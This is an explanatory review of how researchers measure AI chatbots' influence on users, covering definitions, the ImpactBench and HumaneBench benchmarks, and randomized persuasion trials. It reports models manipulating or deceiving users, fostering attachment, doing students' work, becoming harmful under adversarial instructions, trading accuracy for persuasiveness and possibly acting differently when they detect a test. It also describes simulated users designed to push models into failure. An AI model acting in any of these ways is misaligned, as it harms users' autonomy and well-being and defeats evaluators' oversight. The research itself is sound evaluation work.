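# Measuring how AI systems influence users: choice of metrics, standards of evidence, and text versus voice

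## What it means to measure an AI system's influence on a person

Large language models are AI systems that learn patterns from very large collections of text and produce replies in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them for help with work, study, health and money, or sometimes just for company. A third of the 2,028 UK adults surveyed in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

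Talking to a chatbot may change a person's opinion, mood or plans. Researchers at AI companies, universities and government institutes are trying to measure such changes but have not agreed on a method. Many tests measure what AI systems can do, such as pass a bar exam or write working code. But the Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that spent years on the harms of social media, sees no rigorous and credible way yet to measure how these systems affect people.

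An AI system's influence on a person is hard to measure partly because the change happens in the person's mind. A grader can check a model's answer to a maths problem from the output alone, but whether a user changes their mind depends on who they are, what they thought beforehand and how long they kept talking.

### Influence and its kinds

In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Gausen, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, defines influence as getting people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. This is hard to measure because researchers can't observe what would have happened without the AI system, so they have to estimate it. For example, if a woman talks to a chatbot about an election and then votes for the Greens, the chatbot influenced her vote only if she would have voted differently, or stayed at home, without the conversation.

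Influence in this sense is a neutral term that covers both a student coming to understand a proof and an investor falling for a scam. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a 2023 paper, observes that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many systems are economically and socially valuable because they do. The cases that worry people therefore need narrower terms.

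*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines persuasion, manipulation and deception as successively narrower kinds of influence. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking, in a way the person could in principle resist. It can be rational, relying openly on reasons and evidence, or manipulative, covertly exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. Deception is manipulation that works by creating a false belief. A chatbot that sets out an investment fund's fees and past returns persuades rationally. If it gives the user a false closing date, it deceives. If it says nothing false but keeps returning to the user's fear of missing out, it manipulates without deceiving.

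*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which restricts a person's options by force, and from nudging, which changes how the options are presented.

Other authors draw these lines differently. Some use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats manipulation as overlapping with persuasion and includes influence on emotions as well as on beliefs and decisions. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also has practical consequences. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) concedes that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because many conversations contain both. A one-sided selection of true facts could count as either. Akbulut and colleagues therefore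 call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy", even though they study manipulation, since a good argument may have changed a participant's opinion.

Ordinary definitions of lying require a speaker who does not believe a statement and wants someone else to believe it, but philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs or wants. Jones and Bergen avoid this dispute by using the term "strategic deception" for deception that depends on the system's rewards or instructions. A researcher can test for that by changing the instructions and checking whether the false statements stop.

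Reliance is something a user does or feels as a result of influence, whereas persuasion, manipulation and deception are ways of exerting it. Practical reliance means acting on a system's advice or using its information, which is often sensible. Emotional reliance is closer to attachment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) treats emotional reliance as a concern when a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A user can rely on a system in either sense without having been manipulated by it.

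### The AI Security Institute's three capabilities

Gausen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies risks from advanced AI, divide a model's capacity to influence people into three capabilities. Deception is misinforming users deliberately and strategically. Persuasion is directly convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions. Relationship-seeking is producing replies that encourage users to treat the model as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions. According to Kirk and colleagues, such replies contain humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signals of investment in the user.

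The scheme treats deception and persuasion as separate capabilities, whereas Jones and Bergen treat deception as a special case of persuasion. Adding relationship-seeking also lets the scheme include effects on feelings, which Jones and Bergen leave out by defining influence as changes in beliefs or behaviour. A system can also combine these capabilities. It might lie to win a user over, or use the rapport it has built to argue more effectively, so one conversation can count as evidence of all three.

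Gausen's scheme leaves a gap because it has no separate heading for "imperceptible influence". The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which groups the risks differently, includes this category for the subtle steering of thoughts, feelings or behaviour for commercial or political ends. For example, a shopping assistant that mentions one brand slightly more often than its rivals could change what people buy over many purchases, even though it does not obviously misinform, argue with or befriend anybody.

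### From a construct to a score

Influence and emotional dependence are constructs, which are things a researcher wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Social scientists have studied constructs such as ideology and democracy for decades. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI should adopt social scientists' method, which separates deciding what to measure from deciding how to measure it.

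The construct of emotional dependence on a chatbot starts as a loose set of ideas, such as missing the chatbot, confiding in nobody else, and feeling lost during an outage. A definition specifies which of these count. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) defines emotional dependence as distress at separation from the chatbot and a perceived need for it. An indicator is something observable that should vary with the construct, such as how strongly a person agrees with a statement about needing the chatbot. A metric is the rule that turns such observations into a number. Here it specifies the statements, the possible answers, and how to combine the answers into one figure between 1 and 5. Applying the rule to people yields a score. After a week of use, participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 1.45, close to the bottom of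 the scale.

Wallach and colleagues criticize AI researchers for often going from a loose idea to a measuring tool without first defining the idea precisely. Clinicians or users who might object to the definition then have only code and scoring rules to object to. When a score looks odd, it is also harder to tell whether the definition or the tool is at fault.

Researchers can measure the same construct with very different metrics. One option is to test the model. OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations that indicate emotional reliance and automatically graded the model's replies against the company's guidelines. An updated version of GPT-5 complied in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the previous version. Such metrics require a judgement about which behaviour is desirable. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues,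 2026) makes that judgement explicit by giving each behaviour it scores a positive or negative sign.

Researchers can also ask the user, as Fang and colleagues did with the questionnaire in their trial. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, gives a typical item from a scale of affective dependence: "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available."

A researcher with access to usage records can look for patterns in what people write or say. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to flag conversations with possible signs of dependence on the chatbot for emotional validation or support, then scored each user by the share of their conversations that were flagged. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened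 emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The figures 97%, 1.45 and 0.15% measure different things. The 97% describes a model's replies to hard cases that OpenAI picked, and it could be the same whether few or many users are dependent. The 1.45 is an average of self-reports, and people can misjudge themselves or prefer not to say. The 0.15% is based on signs of attachment in conversations, so it will miss a user who is deeply attached but never mentions it. None of the three alone shows influence, since even a user who scores 4 out of 5 on dependence may have been that way before using the system.

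### What makes a score believable

Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Researchers have no true value of something like dependence to check a score against, so they gather indirect evidence. Wallach and colleagues add that a tool that works for one purpose or population needs fresh checks for another.

A metric has content validity if it covers the important parts of the construct and leaves out what does not belong. A dependence metric that only counted hours of use would miss distress at losing the chatbot, and it would wrongly count people who use it all day for work as dependent. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* described their own dependence in ways that did not match some time-based measures.

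Discriminant validity means that scores for different constructs don't correlate too strongly. If a dependence scale ranked people in exactly the same order as a loneliness scale, it would probably be measuring loneliness. Fang and colleagues guard against a similar confusion by measuring loneliness separately from contact with other people, since people can feel lonely despite regular contact or have little contact without feeling lonely.

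A metric has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the metric that should be related to the construct it is meant to measure. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success, though one might expect a model that uses more of them to change more minds.

Reliability means that repeated measurements, or different raters, give about the same result. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time when judging whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable. Two people flipping coins would agree about half the time, so this is well above chance but some way from consensus. High reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, a program that flags every conversation containing the word "lonely" will give the same results on every run but is still a poor measure of dependence.

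Researchers very often measure a proxy, something easier to observe than the outcome they care about. The Center for Humane Technology gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or avoid challenging the user. Sycophancy may raise the risk of harm, but it is not itself the harm. Sometimes a proxy is the only ethical option. Akbulut and colleagues could not set out to injure their participants, so they recorded changes in belief and low-stakes behaviour.

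To estimate what would have happened otherwise, an experiment needs a control group, which gets no treatment or a different one. A randomized trial assigns people to groups at random, so the groups are alike on average at the start. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the control group read information cards while others talked to a model, so the comparison shows the effect of conversation beyond that of reading. Every group in Fang and colleagues' four-week study used a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly, but they note that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

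Effect size is the size of the difference between groups. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, separation distress was about 6 percentage points higher with relationship-seeking models than with models steered the other way. Statistical significance instead concerns whether chance could easily have produced the difference. With thousands of participants, even a difference too small to matter in anyone's life can be statistically significant.

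### Where researchers measure, and where they disagree

Researchers study influence in four ways. They can test the model with fixed prompts, simulated users or experts who try to provoke bad behaviour. They can run experiments on people. They can record a person's decision before and after showing them an AI's advice, to see how far the decision moved. Or they can study records of real use.

Gausen says automated tests of the model are the most common method because teams can run them regularly and at scale. She regards randomized trials as the gold standard for measuring effects on people, since influence varies with the user, the length of the interaction and the setting. But trials cost far more, and a developer comparing several versions of a model before release can hardly run a month-long trial on each.

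That tension appears in four disputes. The most basic is about which kinds of influence researchers can measure. A shift of opinion on a tax policy can show up within minutes, while a gradual loss of critical thinking might take years and have many causes. Researchers also disagree about whether scores of model behaviour predict effects on people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that if they did, developers could assess a model's manipulative impact from its observable behaviour before releasing it.

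Anyone measuring influence must also decide whether a metric needs published evidence before it is used. A poor metric can lead developers to target the wrong behaviour, but waiting for evidence has risks too. The Center for Humane Technology recalls that firm evidence on social media arrived after a generation had grown up with it.

The last dispute is over voice, which many chatbots now use. A metric built for text may lack measurement equivalence, that is, the same score may mean something different in speech. When Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on ChatGPT's voice conversations, the classifiers worked from written transcripts, so neither the user's nor the chatbot's tone of voice affected the results.

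## Scoring the model's behaviour in test conversations

The quickest way to study influence is to test the model without human participants. Researchers write a fixed set of test conversations (a behaviour benchmark), run the model on them and count how often it shows a predefined behaviour, such as flattering the user or making a decision for them.

The reasons for scoring a model in test conversations are mostly practical. A developer can run a benchmark on a model that no customer has used yet, change the model and run the same test again. It can also compare the model's score with a rival's on the same test. Comparing models from logs of real chats is more difficult, because one model's users may bring harder problems than another's. Benchmarks can also cover a wide range of behaviour. For ImpactBench, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540 conversations that tested for behaviours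 as different as unlicensed medical advice and pet names.

Testing a model in this way also exposes nobody to harm. A researcher who wants to know how a chatbot treats lonely 14-year-olds can't ethically recruit a few hundred of them and wait to see whether it harms them. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated users as a promising substitute in such cases, and gives young people's use of AI and emotional attachment to it as examples.

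### From single replies to conversations

Most safety tests have scored one reply to one prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that this works for toxic or illegal text, where the words themselves are harmful, but argue that it fails when harm comes from repeated interaction. Their example is a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply could pass a safety test while the companion gradually changes how the student makes decisions and what they depend on emotionally.

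This could happen in several ways. Small effects can add up, as when a manager gets slightly biased advice on one hiring decision after another. Sympathy that is harmless in a single exchange may lead to an unhealthy attachment over many. Some behaviour also appears only later in a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes express human-like desires only after a few turns.

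In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to help weigh a stable but stagnant job against an offer that meant moving away from family and friends. The model suggested a way to compare the two and asked whether the user could afford the move. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." After the user challenged this, the model admitted that it had been too certain and went back to discussing trade-offs. A test that scored only the first or last reply would have missed the overly certain answer.

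Longer tests still miss some effects. ImpactBench stops after six turns, which is enough to detect a model that gives in to pressure but far too short to reproduce the student's months with a companion. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent slow processes such as growing dependence or the loss of a skill, and they plan much longer conversations for the tests that matter most.

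### How ImpactBench works

Researchers at MIT, USC, UC Berkeley and several other universities released ImpactBench in October 2026. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the project began a year earlier at a workshop of 80 experts from more than 40 institutions.

ImpactBench has 809 metrics, each covering one observable behaviour, drawn from 26 smaller benchmarks. Outside experts submitted some of these benchmarks through an open call, and the researchers adapted others from existing work, such as KORA, a test of child safety, and a Stanford list of harms that chatbots might cause. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, drafted metrics from each source. The researchers then checked the drafts against the source and revised, merged or dropped them.

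Each metric has a positive or negative polarity. The model passes a positive metric if it shows the desirable behaviour described, and a negative metric if it avoids the undesirable behaviour described. A higher pass rate is therefore always better. The suite has 460 positive metrics and 349 negative ones.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues illustrate the next steps with a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course and wants the chatbot to choose. The metric is positive, and the model passes only if it invites the learner to weigh the options in light of their own interests and priorities.

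For each metric, GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, writes three scenarios. Each describes the user's circumstances, what they want from the conversation, and a hidden goal of getting the tested model to fail. It also sets the user's moves at certain turns, which the researchers call anchors. For example, the learner might stress at turn three that the enrolment deadline is close. Each scenario then gets a teenage and an adult version, making six per metric. The learner may be at secondary school in one version and in adult education in the other.

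Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner. Its prompt contains the scenario, the name of the metric and a description of what would count as failure. Before each message, it writes a private plan that accounts for the tested model's last reply and the next anchor. Its instructions are to write briefly, reveal things gradually and change tactics if the tested model deflects. A program adds some typos to the messages. The tested model sees only the messages.

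A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, receives the finished conversation and the definition of the behaviour. It may also receive a short clause on how to treat conflicting evidence, since a chatbot might invite the learner to reason in one turn and pick a course for them in the next. In this example, the behaviour counts as present only if the chatbot actually invites the learner to reason. Comparing the two courses isn't enough, because the learner has had no part in the reasoning. The judge decides whether the behaviour is present and gives its reasons in one to three sentences. It isn't given the metric's polarity, which a program applies afterwards to record a pass or a fail.

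A model that invited the learner to reason in four of the six conversations would score 67% on the metric. Across ten models, there are 60 conversations per metric. The overall pass rate on the negative metric for pet names and terms of endearment was 13.3%, meaning that eight of the 60 conversations contained none. A single model's score on a metric is much coarser, because with only six conversations it moves in steps of about 17 percentage points.

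### What the ten models scored

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested six proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Overall, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of conversations scored on positive metrics and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1% of those scored on negative metrics. Pass rates varied far more between models on the negative metrics, from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, than on the positive metrics, where they ranged from 59.2% to 75.1%.

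The results also varied by subject. The table gives four of the weaker subareas, followed by two stronger ones for comparison.

| Subarea | Desirable behaviour shown | Undesirable behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Culture and identity | 70.8% | 36.1% |
| Bias and discrimination | 62.2% | 67.6% |
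| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |

Learning came out worst on both counts. In one conversation, a simulated university student who was short of time asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas. When the student pressed, it supplied the thesis, the outline and then a complete essay, which it called "ready to paste in". It later refused to make up citations, but it was willing to do the student's thinking. The metric's polarity, which is set before the test begins, determines whether this counts for or against the model, though some people would call it good service because the student got what they asked for.

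On health, the models usually gave useful information but often added a diagnosis or recommended medication without involving a clinician. In emotional conversations, they tended to encourage healthy coping but almost always invited the user to keep talking or come back. The pass rate for avoiding such invitations was 1.7%, or one conversation in 60.

The positive and negative metrics test different behaviours, so Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against concluding that doing good is easier for models than avoiding harm. More than half of the headline figure for avoiding harm depends on two sources, the Stanford list and KORA, which supply 183 of the 349 negative metrics. When the researchers gave every benchmark equal weight instead, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth on the negative metrics and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second.

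Differences between teenage and adult users need similar care. Models did slightly better with teenagers on the negative metrics overall, by 2.7 points, but worse on some individual ones. For example, they were 26.7 points less likely to offer a teenager small steps to try alone. Each metric had 30 conversations per age group, so this is a difference of eight conversations. Some other age differences that the researchers highlight, such as how often models undermined the user's other relationships, are differences of two conversations.

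Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that all these scores are proxies. Passing a metric for supporting agency doesn't show that a model's users become more autonomous, and whether such scores predict effects on people at all is a separate dispute. The failure rates also don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Pass-or-fail scoring ignores severity, so a single "dear" could count the same as a conversation full of endearments.

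### How well the checks support the scores

Ten experts from within the project rated samples from each stage. They rated 75.9% of the scenarios as good or very good tests of their metrics and the rest as weak or poor. These ratings covered about a tenth of the metrics. The experts found 81.4% of the simulated users somewhat or very realistic.

The anchors made repeated conversations more consistent, as the researchers intended. The team ran the same scenarios several times, and a model auditor checked whether each conversation had covered its planned objectives. The results differed between repeated runs 18.9% of the time without anchors and 6.1% of the time with them. This consistency makes comparisons between models fairer, but it also makes the conversations less like the way people really talk.

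To test the judge's reliability, the team had it score the same 240 conversations three times. All three verdicts matched for 82.5% of them, so in roughly one conversation in six the result depended on the run. The verdicts matched 90% of the time on negative metrics and 75% on positive ones, perhaps because a negative behaviour such as using a pet name is easier to recognize than a positive one such as inviting the user to reason.

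A consistent judge can still be wrong, so the team also compared its verdicts with human judgements. The internal experts agreed with 80.5% of the verdicts, disagreed with 6.9% and were unsure about the rest. A separate panel of 19 outside experts assessed conversations for 18 of the metrics, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.667.

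That agreement is decent, but it covers a small part of the suite. Only 36 of the panel's 162 conversations had more than one reviewer, and on those the experts sometimes disagreed about what a construct such as supported learning includes. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that the review doesn't validate all 809 metrics.

A benchmark with seven negative metrics tests whether models intrude on a user's planning, and all ten models failed every one of its 420 conversations. The models may really intrude every time, but a score of exactly zero could also mean that the definition is too broad or that the judge misreads it. The researchers want to audit both before attributing the result to the models.

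### Other ways of choosing what to score

ImpactBench gathers behaviours from many sources and labels each one good or bad. HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in late 2025, starts from a short list of principles instead. ForkLog reports that HumaneBench's developers scored replies against eight principles drawn from psychology, AI ethics and research on how people use computers. Scores run from 1 to -1, so unlike a pass-or-fail grade, they can distinguish a mediocre reply from a harmful one. According to Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?*, the test has 800 scenarios. In one, a teenager asks whether to skip meals to lose weight.

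The developers ran each model under three sets of instructions. One left the model as it was, another told it to put human well-being first, and the third told it to ignore humane principles. According to ForkLog, the instruction to put well-being first improved every model, by 16% on average. Built In reports that more than two-thirds of the 15 models became actively harmful when told to ignore humane principles. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. A model's score can therefore change greatly with a few lines of instructions that the user may never see.

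In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for 40 persuasive techniques from an existing list in everyday conversations where nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone. They didn't label behaviours as good or bad. They used 40 Reddit posts on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations as opening questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. The simulated users had 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or just asking for facts. In a comparison condition, the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the techniques, after testing it on replies that two experts had labelled.

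The models were not instructed to persuade, but 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common was "logical appeal", in 68.9% of replies. The models relied more on emotion in conversations about mental health, where 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Poungpeth and colleagues also labelled 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts and found a technique in 63.4% of them. The commenters relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony than the models did.

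A measure that flags almost every reply can't distinguish a pushy model from a helpful one. Giving reasons for advice counts as a logical appeal, and most people would want a chatbot to do that. Poungpeth and colleagues note that a message that contains a technique isn't necessarily persuasive. The mix of techniques is more informative. When the researchers told the models to persuade, the use of framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, while prompts for the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points to 3.7% of replies. This is some evidence that the labels reflect a real difference in how the models behave.

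### Pressure, judges and bare models

Some problems come from the test conversation itself. In ImpactBench, the simulated user is told what would count as failure and tries to cause it. The internal experts rated 70.9% of sampled conversations as putting significant or extreme pressure on the model. Most people asking for help with an essay aren't trying to make the model misbehave. Still, real users sometimes push hard too, and a stress test can reveal failures that would take a long time to turn up in ordinary chats.

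It is unclear how much the pressure inflates the failure rate. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested their simulator with and without its adversarial instructions on 12 metrics and three models. The models failed in 35.9% of conversations without the instructions and 39.8% with them, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 12. Failures were therefore common even without the instructions, at least on those metrics. The sample is too small to tell whether the instructions make a large difference or none.

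Simulated users may also represent the range of real users poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which language models misrepresented marginalized groups and made their members seem too alike. The range of users matters because chatbots adapt to the person they seem to be talking to. Studies have found, for example, that models' refusals of dangerous requests vary with the user's apparent identity. ImpactBench varies age but not gender or ethnicity, so it could miss a model that treats women differently from men in the same situation.

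GPT-5.6 Luna judged all the conversations, including its own, and came second on both the positive and the negative metrics, behind GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model. Luna may have been lenient towards replies that resemble what it would have written, or OpenAI's models may have behaved better. The researchers could investigate this by giving the saved conversations to a judge from another company, but the repeat judgements they report all came from Luna. Claude Sonnet 5 also had two roles, since it played the user in its own tests.

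Small gaps between models therefore deserve little weight. Terra beat Luna by 2.1 points on the negative metrics, and the researchers' statistical analysis favours Terra. But that analysis accounts for the choice of metrics, not for how the conversations and verdicts might change if the team ran the simulator or the judge again.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, and could then behave better than usual or even act out the bad behaviour the researchers seem to be looking for. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to make their simulated users convincing and scanned the transcripts for leaked instructions, but they couldn't determine to what extent the models had detected the test.

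Finally, ImpactBench tests models through the interfaces that companies offer to software developers, whereas most people use a finished product. A product may add hidden instructions, memory of earlier chats and filters, any of which can change how the model behaves. HumaneBench's results give an idea of how much instructions alone can change behaviour. Memory could greatly affect emotional dependence, since a chatbot that remembers last month's conversations may be harder to give up than one that starts afresh. Testing through developer interfaces can also make a model look worse than the product. Some companies offer special modes for learning or for children that aren't available through these interfaces, so the 16.3% on learning describes the models without them.

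## Measuring changes in belief and action by experiment

To find out whether talking to a chatbot changes what people believe or do, researchers need to compare people who had the conversation with people who didn't. A benchmark can show that a model flatters or pressures a simulated user, but it can't measure these changes because a simulated user has no opinions of its own.

A randomized trial can test whether discussing a wealth tax with a chatbot changes people's minds, because chance decides who has the conversation. If the people who had it then differ from those who didn't by more than chance can explain, the conversation caused the difference. Without random assignment, the comparison would be misleading, since people who bring up the tax themselves may already be changing their minds.

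A trial also works without any theory of how the model persuades. Benchmarks count behaviours that somebody has defined, whereas a trial also measures the effects of tactics that nobody has named. Tactics that look sinister but change nobody's mind don't add to the measured effect.

### The before-and-after design

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used the standard design with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Each participant answered three questions about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then had a typed conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten, and on average they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes. Afterward they answered the same questions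 again. A randomly assigned control group had no persuasive conversation.

The control group's average stands in for what the other participants would have thought without the conversation:

average effect = mean opinion afterwards in the conversation group − mean opinion afterwards in the control group

Researchers usually code the answers so that a positive number means movement towards the side the model argued for.

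The formula doesn't use the first set of answers. Researchers collect them because people's opinions differ widely, and most of the difference between two people after a chat was there before it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimate the effect with a regression:

opinion afterwards = a + b × opinion before + effect × c

Here c is 1 for people in the conversation group and 0 for the control group. The regression removes the variation that people's first answers predict, which makes the estimate more precise. It also corrects for small chance differences between the groups at the start.

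People who quit partway can bias the comparison. If everyone who found the chatbot annoying closed the window, those who remained would appear more persuaded than the full group would have been. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants in the *Levers* trial dropped out after assignment, and the rate differed somewhat between conditions. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that these people had not changed their minds, and the main results held.

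### The choice of control group

In an invented trial, a chatbot argues for lowering the voting age. Participants' average support starts at 50 in every group and rises to 62 among those who talk to the chatbot. The table shows the chatbot's effect compared with three possible control groups.

| What the control group does | Support afterwards | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chats about gardening | 53 | 9 points |
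| Reads a 200-word argument | 59 | 3 points |
| Watches a campaign video | 62 | 0 points |

The chatbot group rose by 12 points, but the gardening group rose by 3 without hearing any argument, perhaps because the questions made them think. The chatbot's effect relative to the gardening chat is therefore 9 points, which looks large. The same chatbot conversations show no effect relative to the video, so the estimate depends on the comparison group.

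Real trials show the same pattern. In the *Levers* trial, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) further than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.6 points (52%). Even so, the messages, which take about a minute to read, had around 70% of the conversations' effect.

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that no control group is inherently correct, since each answers a different question. He describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, chatting with an anonymous stranger, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot reduced loneliness and YouTube did not, but the stranger helped about as much as the chatbot. To measure the effect on society, Tappin says, the right comparison is whatever people would otherwise have been doing, but researchers often don't know what that is.

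A political campaign might use an advertisement instead of a chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real advertisements in a trial of American participants. Chatbots arguing for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points compared with a group that watched an unrelated video. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points.

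The researchers planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but the video page was blank, so they used an estimate from an earlier study. Reweighting it to match their new participants lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 points for the chatbots. The tuition result is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to the video or the chatbot. Even there, the chatbot's advantage is per person reached, and Tappin points out that far fewer people may be willing to debate a chatbot for several minutes than to watch a short ad.

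### Comparing models and people

Chen and colleagues' benchmark scores models by their effect on people. They tested seven models from four companies across two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of participants to the side it argued for, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The standard errors are between 3 and 5 percentage points, so these overall figures don't clearly separate models ranked next to each other, though the order was the same on both issues.

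The models' ranking depended on their instructions and on how persuasion was scored, so a persuasion score describes a model under particular instructions and a particular scoring rule. When Chen and colleagues told the models only to persuade, GPT-5's effect was 20.4 points and Claude's was 17.4. When they told both to rely on facts and evidence, GPT-5's effect fell to 11.0 and Claude's rose to 20.3. In the first experiment, Grok 4 moved people's views on the minimum wage the least, by average change on a five-point scale, but a larger share of people ended up on its side than on GPT-4.1's.

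The *Levers* trial had found that the same instruction to use information raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. It also found that the most persuasive setups tended to be the least accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. Measuring only the effect on opinion would miss this drop in accuracy, so a developer worried about manipulation would also have to examine what the model said.

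Skilled human persuaders provide a benchmark for judging whether such effects are large. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 6,923 people typed conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI models beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to prepare.

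The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI. The AI's messages normally averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. The debaters matched it only when the researchers held it to about 50 words every minute and a half, the debaters' own pace. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of material it can deliver in text, so the advantage might be smaller in a spoken conversation.

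### How long the change lasts

Most trials measure opinion within minutes of the conversation. In the *Levers* trial, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The trial with expert persuaders had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants answered the opinion questions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The trials used different issues and models, so their results don't form a single decay curve. But an effect measured on the day of the conversation is a poor predictor of its size months later.

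A common objection is that participants guess what the researchers want and go along with it. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness can hardly explain an effect that lasts for months. This is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up, but politeness may still have contributed to the 11 points that disappeared.

Other evidence makes the objection less worrying. According to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), Mummolo and Peterson told participants the hypothesis in a 2019 test with more than 12,000 people, and the effects did not change. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that telling participants a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced persuasion, whereas a wish to please researchers should have increased it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*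 (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation also helped people resist.

### From opinions to actions

Researchers can also meet the objection by asking participants to do something more demanding than ticking a box. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK participants to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A model talked to each person in the treatment group for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign. It was instructed not to reveal that aim. The control group talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

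Participants who said yes afterwards were counted as signing only if they also went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive messages from the organization behind the petition and pressed the button. They could give up at any point.

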